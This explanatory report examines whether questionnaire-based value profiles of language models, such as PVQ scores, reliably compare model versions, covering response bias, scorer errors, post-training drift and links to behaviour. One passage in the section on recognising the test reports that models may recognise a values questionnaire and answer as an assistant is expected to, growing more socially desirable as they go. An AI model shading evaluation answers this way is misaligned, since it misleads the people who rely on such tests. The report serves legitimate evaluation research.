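A tendency to agree with everything can look like a trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two with pairs of opposite statements. For example, a neurotic person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A model that rates both at 4 on a five-point scale shows a bias of one point towards agreement and no sign of neuroticism or calm.

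One study compared the answers of 56 models and 20,993 people to a 300-item personality questionnaire. People who agreed more with the statements for a trait agreed less with the opposite statements, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, these correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Bias was somewhat lower in commercial models than in open ones, so a more capable successor may well use the scale differently.

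These figures do not apply directly to a centred value profile. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preferences, and the bias they describe is a constant that raises or lowers all of a model's ratings on a scale. Centring removes such a constant, but it can't restore differences that disappear at the end of the scale. If the old version gives benevolence a mixture of 5s and 6s and universalism only 5s, benevolence ranks higher. If the new version adds one point wherever it can, both values get only 6s and are tied. A version that uses the extremes more often can also be much further from its predecessor even if it ranks the values in the same order.

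The PVQ cannot directly measure agreement bias because every portrait describes someone who holds the value. An analyst would have to add portraits of people who consider the value unimportant.

### Recognising the test, and answering what was once refused

The PVQ is widely available online, and models have become more familiar with it. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) removed the most informative word from each item in PVQ-40 and three other questionnaires and asked 21 models to supply it. On average across the four questionnaires, GPT-4o recovered 40% of the words, GPT-4.1 46% and GPT-5 79%. Some words are easy to guess from the rest of the item, so the rise between versions is more informative than the percentages themselves.

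The researchers also told the models which score to aim for on each item. GPT-4o missed the target by an average of 0.77 points, GPT-4.1 by 0.44 and GPT-5 by 0.10, while random answers would miss by about two points. This shows only that newer models can produce a desired profile on request. But a version that recognises a values test might give the answers it has learned an assistant should give. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models' answers became more socially desirable as they worked through a questionnaire, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and that the effect was stronger in more capable models. This is another reason to put each portrait in a separate conversation.

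The same article cites a refusal rate of nearly 30% for standard human questionnaires across major models. Scoring only the portraits that both versions rated solves the problem of missing ratings, but a new version trained to refuse less often may answer "not like me at all" where its predecessor declined to compare itself with anyone. The new version's low score for power would then partly reflect the same reluctance that led its predecessor to refuse.

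### Items that reveal what they measure

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaire profiles with how likely models are to produce particular replies. They tested eight open models on PVQ-40 and PVQ-21, then gave them the 104 everyday questions from Value Portrait. For each question, they calculated the probability that the model would write each of the five existing replies, rather than asking it for a rating. To score a value, they averaged the log-probabilities of the replies labelled with it, first within each question and then across questions.

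The rankings from the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74, but the probability-based ranking correlated at only 0.31 with PVQ-40 and 0.28 with PVQ-21. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for reply length. In all eight models, the probability-based ranking placed power higher and hedonism lower than PVQ-40 did. Most other values moved in different directions from model to model, so no single correction could convert one profile into the other.

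The models' questionnaire ratings were also much more consistent than their reply probabilities. On PVQ-40, the value a portrait belonged to explained 53% of the variation in ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. Value labels explained no more of the variation in reply probabilities than expected by chance.

Song and colleagues suspected that the questionnaire items were easier to recognise, so they asked the models whether each item measured a given value or personality trait. The average F1 score was 0.69 for PVQ-40 and 0.09 for Value Portrait, where 1 means that a model found every correct match and made no false ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the Value Portrait labels, some of which few readers would guess. The labels do carry some information, because ratings by people who had no part in setting them fit the labels better than chance.

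When a portrait's wording is obvious, respondents may answer consistently because they recognise the value rather than because they hold it. Obvious wording is not necessarily a flaw, though, since a respondent has to understand a portrait to answer it. To test this concern, Song and colleagues rewrote the portraits with less obvious wording. The share of variation explained by the values fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). This was a weak test because the rewriting barely reduced the models' ability to recognise the items (F1 across values fell from 0.70 to 0.63). The same experiment with a personality questionnaire gave a much clearer result.

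Four comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions are more directly relevant to model versions. Instruction tuning raised the share of explained variation from 42% to 61% with the original portraits, but made no difference with the rewritten ones (45% before and after). Four pairs are suggestive at best, but if the result holds, post-training can sharpen a profile by strengthening a model's response to obvious wording. An analyst would also have reported a different shift depending on the measure used, because the values that changed on PVQ-40 were unrelated to those that changed in the reply probabilities (average cosine similarity −0.10, where 1 would mean the same pattern of change).

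### How the top value depends on the format

STONIC offers the broadest test of whether different formats give the same profile. Chetvergov and colleagues collected ratings, choices and free answers from 35 model configurations on the same 5,144 situations, made up of the 104 questions from Value Portrait and 5,040 dilemmas about AI risks, everyday life and moral choices. The models also completed PVQ-40.

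In the study, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Even between ratings and choices, the correlation ranged from −0.38 to 0.95 across models. With only ten values, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.43 about one time in ten. The median correlation between PVQ-40 and free answers was only 0.04, but the portraits and the situations differ in content as well as format.

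The next table shows the average rank of each value in each format.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Separate ratings | Forced choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
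| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity ranks ninth on the questionnaire but first in the separate ratings. Only the low rank of power holds in every format. Many models gave too few usable answers in some formats, so the columns cover between 14 and 34 configurations. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing different sets of models, which does not affect the within-model correlations.

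The weak correlations are more likely to come from differences between the tasks and from the software that assigns values to text than from careless free answers. When the models later had to choose between their own answer and one of the existing replies, all 17 configurations with enough valid data preferred their own.

The choice of that software, the scorer, can change which value comes first. With the study's main scorer, benevolence came first in the free answers and universalism second to last. When the researchers kept the first stage of the scorer and replaced the second with another classifier, universalism came first. The main scorer measures whether an answer supports or opposes a value, while the replacement only detects whether the value is present. The main scorer is also less sensitive. It found no value in nearly half of the answers, compared with only 4% for the replacement.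 Using the same scorer for both versions is essential, but it may not be enough. If the new version writes longer answers, a scorer may find more values in them just because they are longer.

### How better reading could reorder neighbouring values

A new version may also understand the items better than its predecessor. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models identify the value a text expresses. Each of 21 model runs received the same 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and was asked for the three most fitting values in order. One run produced too many invalid answers to analyse. In the other 20, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the three choices 89.2% of the time.

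About half of the errors (50.9%) were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected from the models' general preferences for certain labels. Many of these confusions went mainly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They also mistook tradition for conformity in 13.7% of cases and conformity for security in 16.5%, but rarely did the reverse.

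Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Two language models supplied the reference labels, and two people labelling the same text agreed only 62.4% of the time. But on the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference label, the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6%, and the same confusions remained.

Errors like these could affect a value ranking if a model rates a misread portrait as it would rate the value it mistakes it for. Confusing two values with each other normally narrows the gap between them without reversing their order. With three values, the order can change. Suppose a model would rate tradition at 3.6, conformity at 3.5 and security at 4.6 if it read every portrait correctly. With the error rates above, and ignoring the rare reverse errors, its scores would be:

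Tradition: 0.863 × 3.6 + 0.137 × 3.5 = 3.59

Conformity: 0.835 × 3.5 + 0.165 × 4.6 = 3.68

A model might rank conformity above tradition because it misclassifies some conformity portraits as describing security, which it rates more highly. If the next version has the same priorities but classifies every portrait correctly, tradition would move ahead. The reordering would be perfectly repeatable and would look like a small change in priorities.

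The effect is probably smaller on the PVQ, whose portraits state their values more plainly than the Russian texts. A model can also rate a portrait about nature sensibly without knowing that Schwartz classifies it under universalism. But in Song and colleagues' tests, the F1 for recognising PVQ-40 items ranged from 0.49 for the small Gemma3-4B to 0.79 for three larger or older models, so comparing a small version with a large one carries some risk.

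The risk is greater if a language model scores free text. If 50 answers express universalism and 40 express benevolence, a scorer that mislabels 29.5% of the universalism answers as benevolence will count about 35 for universalism and 55 for benevolence. Switching to a more accurate scorer between two rounds of testing could therefore reverse the order of the two values even if the model under study hasn't changed.

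### Whether a repeatable profile is enough

Researchers who use these questionnaires can reply that the standard is too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that researchers dispute the need for strict invariance even when comparing countries. The benchmark uses Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which concern freedom of choice and equality of opportunity. Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement, although another researcher found that only the part of the index about reproductive choice was comparable across countries. On this view, an index can be meaningful if it predicts facts outside the questionnaire, even if individual questions work somewhat differently in each country.

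This is a fair argument, but it requires outside facts. With dozens of countries, researchers can check whether an index rises and falls with, for example, the quality of democracy. Two model versions provide only one difference, which cannot establish a correlation. The argument would be stronger for a study that compared the profiles of 20 or more versions with an independent measure of how they act.

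Repeatability alone is weaker evidence that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both versions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that a reliable test is not necessarily valid, and Meyer and colleagues found that response bias can make a model's answers look reliable. A repeatable result may also depend on the choice of test. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 gave more right-wing answers on economics in Spanish than in English on one political test, but not on another. Both tests are meant to measure economic ideology, so the first result cannot be taken simply as a description of the model's ideology.

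A repeatable profile still shows how a version answers under a fixed procedure. A developer could use it to flag releases that need a closer look, because a large shift from one release to the next means that something in the training or the software has changed. This works even if "benevolence" is the wrong name for the score that moved, but the name must be right to support a claim that the new version gives more priority to helping people.

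### Checks to run

Each check in the table tests one alternative explanation. Both versions should go through all the checks that apply.

| Check | What to do | Result that counts against a change in priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Individual portraits | List the change in each portrait's rating | One portrait accounts for most of the shift |
| Use of the scale | Compare the mean, the spread and the share of highest and lowest ratings | The value's ratings have reached the end of the scale in one version |
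| Opposite portraits | Add people to whom the value is unimportant | Ratings rise for both the portrait and its opposite |
| Refusals | Leave out every portrait that either version often refused | The shift disappears |
| Recognition | Ask in a separate conversation which value each portrait expresses, and rescore those that both versions identify | The shift disappears |
| Value anchors | Have both versions answer as people who prize each value in turn | The versions relate the same values to each other differently |
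| Less obvious wording | Rewrite the portraits to describe concrete behaviour | The shift appears only with the original wording |
| Forced ranking | Have both versions put all the statements in order | The shift appears only in ratings |
| Second scorer | Score any free text in another way | The shift disappears or reverses |

The first two checks and the one for refusals should come first because they need only the answers the analyst has already collected. Rewritten portraits need a separate check, because new wording may change the value a portrait expresses. An analyst can ask the same people to complete both the standard form and the rewritten one, then see whether the two sets of scores agree.

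Forced ranking removes differences in scale use. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, a computer sorted each model's ranking of 140 statements into nine columns of fixed size, so no model could put everything near the top. The results still varied noticeably with the prompt's wording, so this format needs its own estimate of the noise floor.

If the shift fails one of these checks, the analyst can often still report a narrower finding, such as a higher rating for a single portrait.

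## Tracing a shift to training data, post-training or reasoning

The cause of a difference between two versions can remain unknown even when the difference exceeds the noise floor and holds up under every check of the questionnaire. Suppose universalism really rose from one release to the next. The developer may have trained a new base model on different text, made it larger, fine-tuned it on different example answers, changed the preference optimisation, rewritten the system prompt, or set the model to reason before it answers. When several of these change together, the comparison is confounded, and nobody can tell from the two profiles which change mattered.

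Knowing what caused a shift helps an analyst predict whether it will appear in other deployments or assistants. If the shift came from the system prompt, it may disappear when a business writes its own prompt. If it came from the base model, it may reappear in other assistants built on that model.

### What can be separated

To isolate a cause, the analyst needs a pair of models that differ in only one respect. Some of these pairs require checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training.

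| Comparison | What stays the same | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One model under two system prompts | Weights, reasoning mode | System prompt |
| One model with reasoning on and off | Weights, system prompt | Reasoning |
| Checkpoints before and after preference optimisation | Base model, fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
| Checkpoints before and after supervised fine-tuning | Base model | Fine-tuning, including learning to answer questions at all |
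| Two base models given the same post-training | Post-training data and method | Corpus, size, architecture |
| Two public releases | Often nothing | Any of the above |

For closed models, outsiders can usually make only the first two comparisons, and only if the service offers both settings. They can query only the finished system. The developer rarely publishes the corpus, the fine-tuning data or the checkpoints between stages, and may not say whether a new release has a new base model. Even if the developer describes a change, outsiders can't undo it while keeping everything else the same.

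Open weights make more comparisons possible, but developers often publish only the base model and the finished assistant. Researchers who want to separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference optimisation may have to do the post-training themselves.

### Two bases crossed with two recipes

A developer with two base models and two post-training recipes could train all four combinations and give each the same questionnaire. The table shows invented centred scores for universalism.

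| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| New base | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The public sees only the old base with the old recipe (0.40) and the new base with the new recipe (1.20), a rise of 0.80. The other two combinations allow the developer to divide up that rise. The main effect of the recipe is its average effect across the two bases, and the main effect of the base is its average effect across the two recipes:

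Recipe: ((0.70 − 0.40) + (1.20 − 0.50)) ÷ 2 = 0.50

Base: ((0.50 − 0.40) + (1.20 − 0.70)) ÷ 2 = 0.30

The interaction is the difference between the recipe's effects on the two bases:

Interaction: (1.20 − 0.50) − (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.40

The new recipe raises universalism by 0.30 on the old base and by 0.70 on the new one, so it would seem to account for 0.30 of the total 0.80 rise if the developer changed the recipe first, and for 0.70 if the base changed first. The main effects average over the two orders and credit the recipe with five eighths of the rise. With an interaction this large, no single share describes the recipe's contribution, so a report should give both 0.30 and 0.70.

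If each score has an independent standard error of 0.05, the standard error is also 0.05 for each main effect but 0.10 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes about four times as much data. These figures cover only measurement noise. Training runs on the same data with different random seeds can also produce somewhat different profiles, and the developer would have to repeat the training to find out how different.

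Each further factor with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so adding reasoning would require eight profiles. Reasoning and the system prompt are easy to add because neither requires new training.

### When fine-tuning sets a model's stances

The most detailed evidence on the stages of post-training comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The study post-trained four open base models and tested them at checkpoints along the way. It used two model families: Llama 3, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion.

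Bhatia and colleagues measured models' stances on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, rather than Schwartz values. For each topic, they took 50 questions from a collection written by people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o labeled each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. They averaged GPT-4o's probabilities for each label to get the model's stance on a topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

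The researchers then calculated two figures for each stance and training stage:

Drift magnitude = probability of the stance at the end − probability at the start

Drift time = steps taken to come close to the stance's highest or lowest point ÷ all steps in the stage

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that point.

These stances do not translate directly into a value profile. A model might become more favourable to immigration because it gives more weight to tolerance, because it gives less weight to societal security, or because its training examples expressed agreement on every topic. The study also counts refusals as neutral, whereas a refusal to rate a PVQ portrait is a missing answer.

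Bhatia and colleagues used two public datasets for supervised fine-tuning. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI chatbots, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. Training on WildChat raised the probability that Llama 3 3B would give a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

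The models' new stances resembled those in the training data. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach opinions, so a model's value profile can shift without developers deciding to change its values.

Fine-tuning may shift values even earlier than the drift time indicates. Training on WildChat took about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so a drift time of 0.09 probably corresponds to the first checkpoint after the start. Part of this early change may come from learning to answer questions at all, since the researchers had to add "Response:" after each question to get base models to respond.

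The same experiment is a real counterpart to the invented table, because the researchers trained both Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B on each dataset. WildChat led to more neutral answers about immigration and Alpaca to more supportive ones on both bases, even though the bases are unrelated. The sizes of the two datasets' effects are harder to compare, because WildChat has more than five times as many training examples as Alpaca.

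### How much preference optimisation changes

After fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues applied three common methods of preference optimisation, all of which learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better:

- PPO trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the fine-tuned version.
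- DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the fine-tuned version as its reference point.
- SimPO makes a similar comparison without a reference version, and its push weakens once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

They first used two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that preference optimisation caused "minimal to no value drift". They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers taking similar stances and differing mostly in tone, length or style.

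To test the explanation, they created pairs with a clear difference in stance. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was the preferred one, and in the other it was the opposing answer. The table shows the results for immigration, starting from Llama 3 3B fine-tuned on WildChat. (The researchers do not name the starting model for the UltraFeedback figures, but it appears to be the same one.)

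| Method | UltraFeedback: change in support | Pairs favouring support: change in support | Pairs favouring opposition: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

DPO changed the model's stance when the preference pairs favoured a different one. The lack of change with ordinary data is therefore not a general property of preference optimisation, and a developer who altered the preference data between releases could have shifted the value profile at this stage.

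"Minimal to no" also understates the drift with ordinary data. SimPO increased support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 from fine-tuning on Alpaca, and increased support for climate action by 0.27. On the three topics that Bhatia and colleagues tabulate, every method made neutral answers less likely, by 0.05 to 0.24. One would expect this if the people and models judging the answers preferred helpful replies to refusals. Most of the changes are smaller than the 0.38 from WildChat, but they would be large enough to matter in a comparison of versions.

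The differences between methods are less certain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to the methods' mathematical objectives, but the learning rate may also have contributed. They gave DPO a rate twenty times higher than the other two methods, so each of its training steps could change the weights more. They followed recommended settings, which makes the results realistic.

Their general descriptions of the methods also have exceptions. They describe DPO as moving a model only partway towards a stance that was rare after fine-tuning, but on abortion it raised opposition by 0.90. They describe PPO as largely preserving existing stances, but for another starting model it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO.

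Supervised fine-tuning seems the first place to look for the cause of a shift, but the evidence doesn't rule out preference optimisation. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for safety in Google's Gemini. For other closed models, outsiders don't know the relative size of the two stages.

### Comparing a base model with its assistant

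Many open releases include a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it. Both have the same pretraining corpus and size, so a difference between their value profiles comes from post-training or from how each model handles the test.

In their 106-model study, Zhang and colleagues plot the base and instruction-tuned versions of Bloom-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each pair, instruction tuning moved the centre of the model's answers. For Llama 2, the distance from the human centre on their two-dimensional map barely changed, from 4.02 to 3.84, while for Llama 3.1 it rose from 1.70 to 7.74. They give no distances for Bloom. The Llama distances contradict their statement that tuning moved earlier Llama models away from the human reference and that this deviation diminished in newer ones such as Llama 3.1.

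Tuning may have changed Llama 2's values despite the small shift reported for it. Zhang and colleagues calculate a shift as the difference between the two versions' distances from the human centre, so a model that moved to the opposite side of the centre and ended up equally far away would have a shift of zero. The distances also come from the map that misplaced several GPT models, so even the large change for Llama 3.1 needs confirmation in the original ten dimensions.

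Chetvergov and colleagues compared 13 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in STONIC. They chose five outcomes in advance and corrected for testing all five. None was statistically significant, and the smallest corrected p-value was 0.0781. They drew no conclusion about whether instruction tuning changes values.

This is weak evidence that tuning has no effect. A base model continues text, so after a question it may write another question or an essay instead of choosing one of the permitted answers. Chetvergov and colleagues treat such output as missing, which leaves fewer pairs to compare. A two-sided sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.0781 if only seven pairs had usable data and all seven changed in the same direction (2/128, multiplied by five for the correction). If that happened, no result could have been significant, however consistent the effect.

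If analysts score only the items that both models answered, those items may not represent the whole questionnaire, which is also a problem with refusals. They can instead calculate the probability a base model gives to each permitted answer, which does not require the model to write one. They should then use the same method for the assistant and report the total probability of the permitted answers. If that total is 2%, the relative probabilities of those answers may be a poor guide to the model's usual output.

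### Reasoning before answering

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate because the weights can stay the same. Zhang and colleagues asked models the same survey questions with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". On average, reasoning raised hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered power by 0.014.

These changes are small, but they could reorder values with similar scores. If hedonism were less than 0.07 behind power when a model answered directly, the average effect would put it ahead. An analyst who compared an old version answering directly with a new one that reasoned might then attribute the new order to training.

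Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a move towards conservation and self-enhancement. The fall in the power score doesn't fit this interpretation well, since power is one of the two self-enhancement values. The scores also depend on the language models that assigned survey questions to values, so the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) might give a different pattern.

Reasoning also made models 10% to 14% less sensitive to economic pressure, social norms and social rank in the situation the prompt described, and 13% more sensitive to risk. The effect of reasoning on a value profile may therefore depend on the prompt. A comparison that includes both reasoning and the system prompt needs profiles with reasoning on and off under each system prompt.

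These figures do not apply directly to models trained to reason, such as those in Value Portrait, because that training can also change a model's value profile.

### How far each intervention moves a value

Zhang and colleagues also tried to shift individual values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used a targeted prompt, an instruction to reason from a particular perspective, supervised fine-tuning, and DPO. For each value, they recommended the least resource-intensive method that shifted it far enough. The table shows some of the results. The figures appear to be absolute changes in a score between 0 and 1, although some of the formulas divide the change by the number of tokens or training examples.

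| Model and value | Prompt | Reasoning | Fine-tuning | DPO | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, power | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.495 | Training |
| Llama, hedonism | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.492 | 0.306 | Prompt |
| Llama, universalism | 0.240 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.268 | Reasoning |
| Qwen, power | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.835 | 0.335 | Training |
| Qwen, universalism | 0.296 | 0.126 | 0.264 | 0.071 | Prompt |
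| Qwen, tradition | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.093 | Further pre-training |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the score further than DPO in 19 of 20 cases (ten values in each of two models). This fits what Bhatia and colleagues found, that fine-tuning has the larger effect, although here both kinds of training aimed to change values. In five of the 20 cases, a prompt moved the score further than fine-tuning did, so an undisclosed change to a system prompt could produce a shift as large as one from new training data.

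The recommendations are less reliable than the measurements. Zhang and colleagues based the threshold for "far enough" on differences between countries, but they do not state its value. They also make exceptions when training moves a value much further than a prompt does, and they seem to apply these exceptions inconsistently. A prompt moved stimulation by 0.500 in both models, and fine-tuning moved it further, yet they recommend a prompt for Llama and training for Qwen. They also describe power in Qwen as a value that a prompt can change, but recommend training for it in their table.

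On a second dataset, 14 of the 20 recommendations matched the least intensive method that worked. But that method was a prompt in 17 of the 20 cases, so recommending a prompt every time would have done better. The table shows that prompts, reasoning and training can all move a profile, but it gives little support to the idea that only pre-training can change some values, such as tradition.

### A change of presentation or a change of values

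If a shift appears only after post-training, one could argue that only the model's presentation has changed. On this view, any values a model has come from its pre-training corpus, and post-training only teaches it how an assistant talks. The new version would then describe itself differently but have the same underlying priorities.

Some evidence supports this view. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on these conversations may become more "neutral" about immigration because it has learned to decline the question, without weighing the considerations any differently. Similarly, in the four pairs Song and colleagues tested, instruction tuning sharpened the value profile when the portraits had obvious wording but not when they were reworded.

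The main reply is that post-training also shapes what the deployed model does. People who ask an assistant about immigration get the post-trained model's answer, even if that answer is a refusal. The case for treating the base model's values as the "real" ones is also weak. The base model has learned to continue texts by authors of every opinion, so the priorities in its output depend heavily on the apparent author of the text it is continuing. Post-training may be what first gives the model fairly consistent priorities.

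Post-training can change the content of answers as well as their manner. The DPO run that raised opposition to abortion by 0.90 turned a mostly neutral model into one that usually took a side. This seems to be more than a change of presentation, even though the researchers designed the training pairs to produce it.

For stances, an analyst can partly separate a change in stance from greater reticence by setting the neutral answers aside. Suppose 40% of a model's answers support a policy and 20% oppose it, and after post-training the figures are 20% and 10%. Half as many answers now take a position, but they still favour the policy two to one, which suggests that the model has mainly become more reticent. If the figures are instead 10% and 20%, the balance has reversed, which reticence alone cannot explain.

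## Testing whether the shift appears in behaviour

A shift in a model's stated priorities can be real and have a known cause without affecting the people who use the model. A version that rates tradition lower than its predecessor may still give the same advice about a family custom. Most published version comparisons compare only the profiles. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also tested choices, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the same side every time, so there was no difference in behaviour for the profiles to predict. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists consistency across releases as a topic for future research.

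### Why two valid profiles are not enough

Validating each version's profile separately isn't enough, because both versions could favour their highly rated values in practical tasks even if the change between the profiles doesn't appear in behaviour. The table gives an invented example for four of the ten values. Its last two columns show how often each version chose the option that favoured a value when it conflicted with another.

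| Value | Old score | New score | Old version's choices | New version's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1.5 | 1.5 | 70% | 70% |
| Security | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| Tradition | 0.0 | −0.5 | 45% | 45% |
| Power | −2.0 | −2.0 | 20% | 20% |

Within each version, value scores and choices correlate above 0.99. Between versions, the score for tradition fell by half a point, but the choices stayed the same. The correlations are high because of what the two profiles share, mainly a low score for power, and the old profile predicts the new version's choices as well as the new profile does.

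The change in scores therefore has to predict a change in choices. For a conflict between values i and j, the relevant change is:

Change in the stated gap = (change in score for i) − (change in score for j)

If the gap falls, the new version should side with i less often. Centring does not affect this gap.

### How well PVQ scores predict what people do

In people, PVQ-RR scores predict behaviour to some extent. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* examined seven value measures as possible predictors of prosocial behaviour, mental health and pro-environmental behaviour, but four were too unreliable to use. Of the other three, PVQ-RR was the strongest predictor of each outcome in a sample of 236 psychology students. It predicted prosocial behaviour better than even a scale on which respondents divide points between themselves and another person, which is itself a prosocial task.

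PVQ-RR had an advantage in this comparison because it provides 19 scores. If all 19 entered the regression, we would expect them to explain about 8% of the variation among 236 people by chance alone (19/235). The same online survey measured both values and behaviour, so a student who wanted to appear caring could do so in both parts. Schwartz's cooperation experiment, in which students divided money, is better evidence in this respect.

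Both studies compared different people at one point in time, so they don't show that people whose tradition score falls go on to behave less traditionally. Such a change within the same person would be the closest human parallel to two versions built on the same base model.

### Stated values and chosen actions in models

Huang, Qin and colleagues gave PVQ-40 to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the answers with the models' choices in 3,000 situations from Reddit posts. For every post, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each wrote ten actions, one per Schwartz value. The researchers arranged these actions into five four-option questions per post, for a total of 15,000. They also tested 47 people on PVQ-40 and about 107 of the questions.

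Stated values and chosen actions correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang, Qin and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing and acting in both groups. However, both correlations appear to be based on only ten average scores. With ten points, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the data cannot show that models are less consistent than people.

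In the same study, Gemini's PVQ-40 scores had an average correlation of only 0.70 with those of the other models, while all the remaining pairs were above 0.85. Yet the chosen actions of any two models, including Gemini, correlated at 0.99 or higher. This matters for comparing versions because a clear difference in stated values predicted almost no difference in action in this test.

The questions may be partly responsible. The average choices of the 47 people also correlated with the models' at 0.99, which suggests that some actions were more sensible than others. In one example, a separated mother learns that her son's father is taking the boy to meet his new partner. Her options include proposing a meeting about their co-parenting agreement and reminding the father of the family's traditions. Someone who values tradition highly might still choose the meeting. A correlation across ten values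 can also hide a change in one of them. If one model chose the traditional action in 4% of cases and another in 6%, the overall correlation would barely change.

Chetvergov and colleagues found that forced choices can agree fairly well with questionnaire ratings, but the prompt can also produce such agreement. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, report that most of the four models they tested chose actions in line with their preferred values. Their prompt first asked which of two values should take priority, then asked for a decision "based on the value you chose". To test whether a profile predicts behaviour, the analyst has to keep the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

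Du and colleagues also repeated every question ten times. GLM4-9B changed its rating at least once on all 40 PVQ portraits, but did not change its action in any of 1,613 scenarios. Mistral-7B never changed a rating, but when it wrote freely about the portraits, it took a consistent stance on only 10% of them. Noise in the questionnaire therefore doesn't reliably predict noise in a task, and each needs its own noise floor.

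### Predicting differences between models

The closest existing test of whether a difference in rankings predicts a difference in behaviour uses values other than Schwartz's. It appears in an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, by an author who signs as Tim. The note uses a public dataset of 43,960 questions, each written to bring two values into conflict. The dataset draws on 3,302 value labels, such as "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". An automatic grader had scored how strongly each model's reply expressed the two values.

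Tim fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each language model's results. This statistical method gives every value a strength θ, chosen so that differences in strength match how often one value beats another:

Probability that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

An additional term accounts for questions whose wording favours one side. Strengths fitted to 90% of the questions predicted the winning value in the other 10% with 62.4% accuracy for o4-mini, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88.1% for Grok-4. Guessing would give 50%. A value ranking can therefore predict at least some models' choices on new questions of the same kind.

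Tim ran a harder test with longer conversations, using Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model questions another over several turns and a grader scores the result. The test covered 20 pairs of values and four models. For example, dramatic craft was 1.73 stronger than narrative restraint for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 stronger for Grok-4, so Grok-4 should lean further towards dramatic craft in conversation. These predictions worked for some pairs of models but not for others, and they worked better when the difference in strengths was large.

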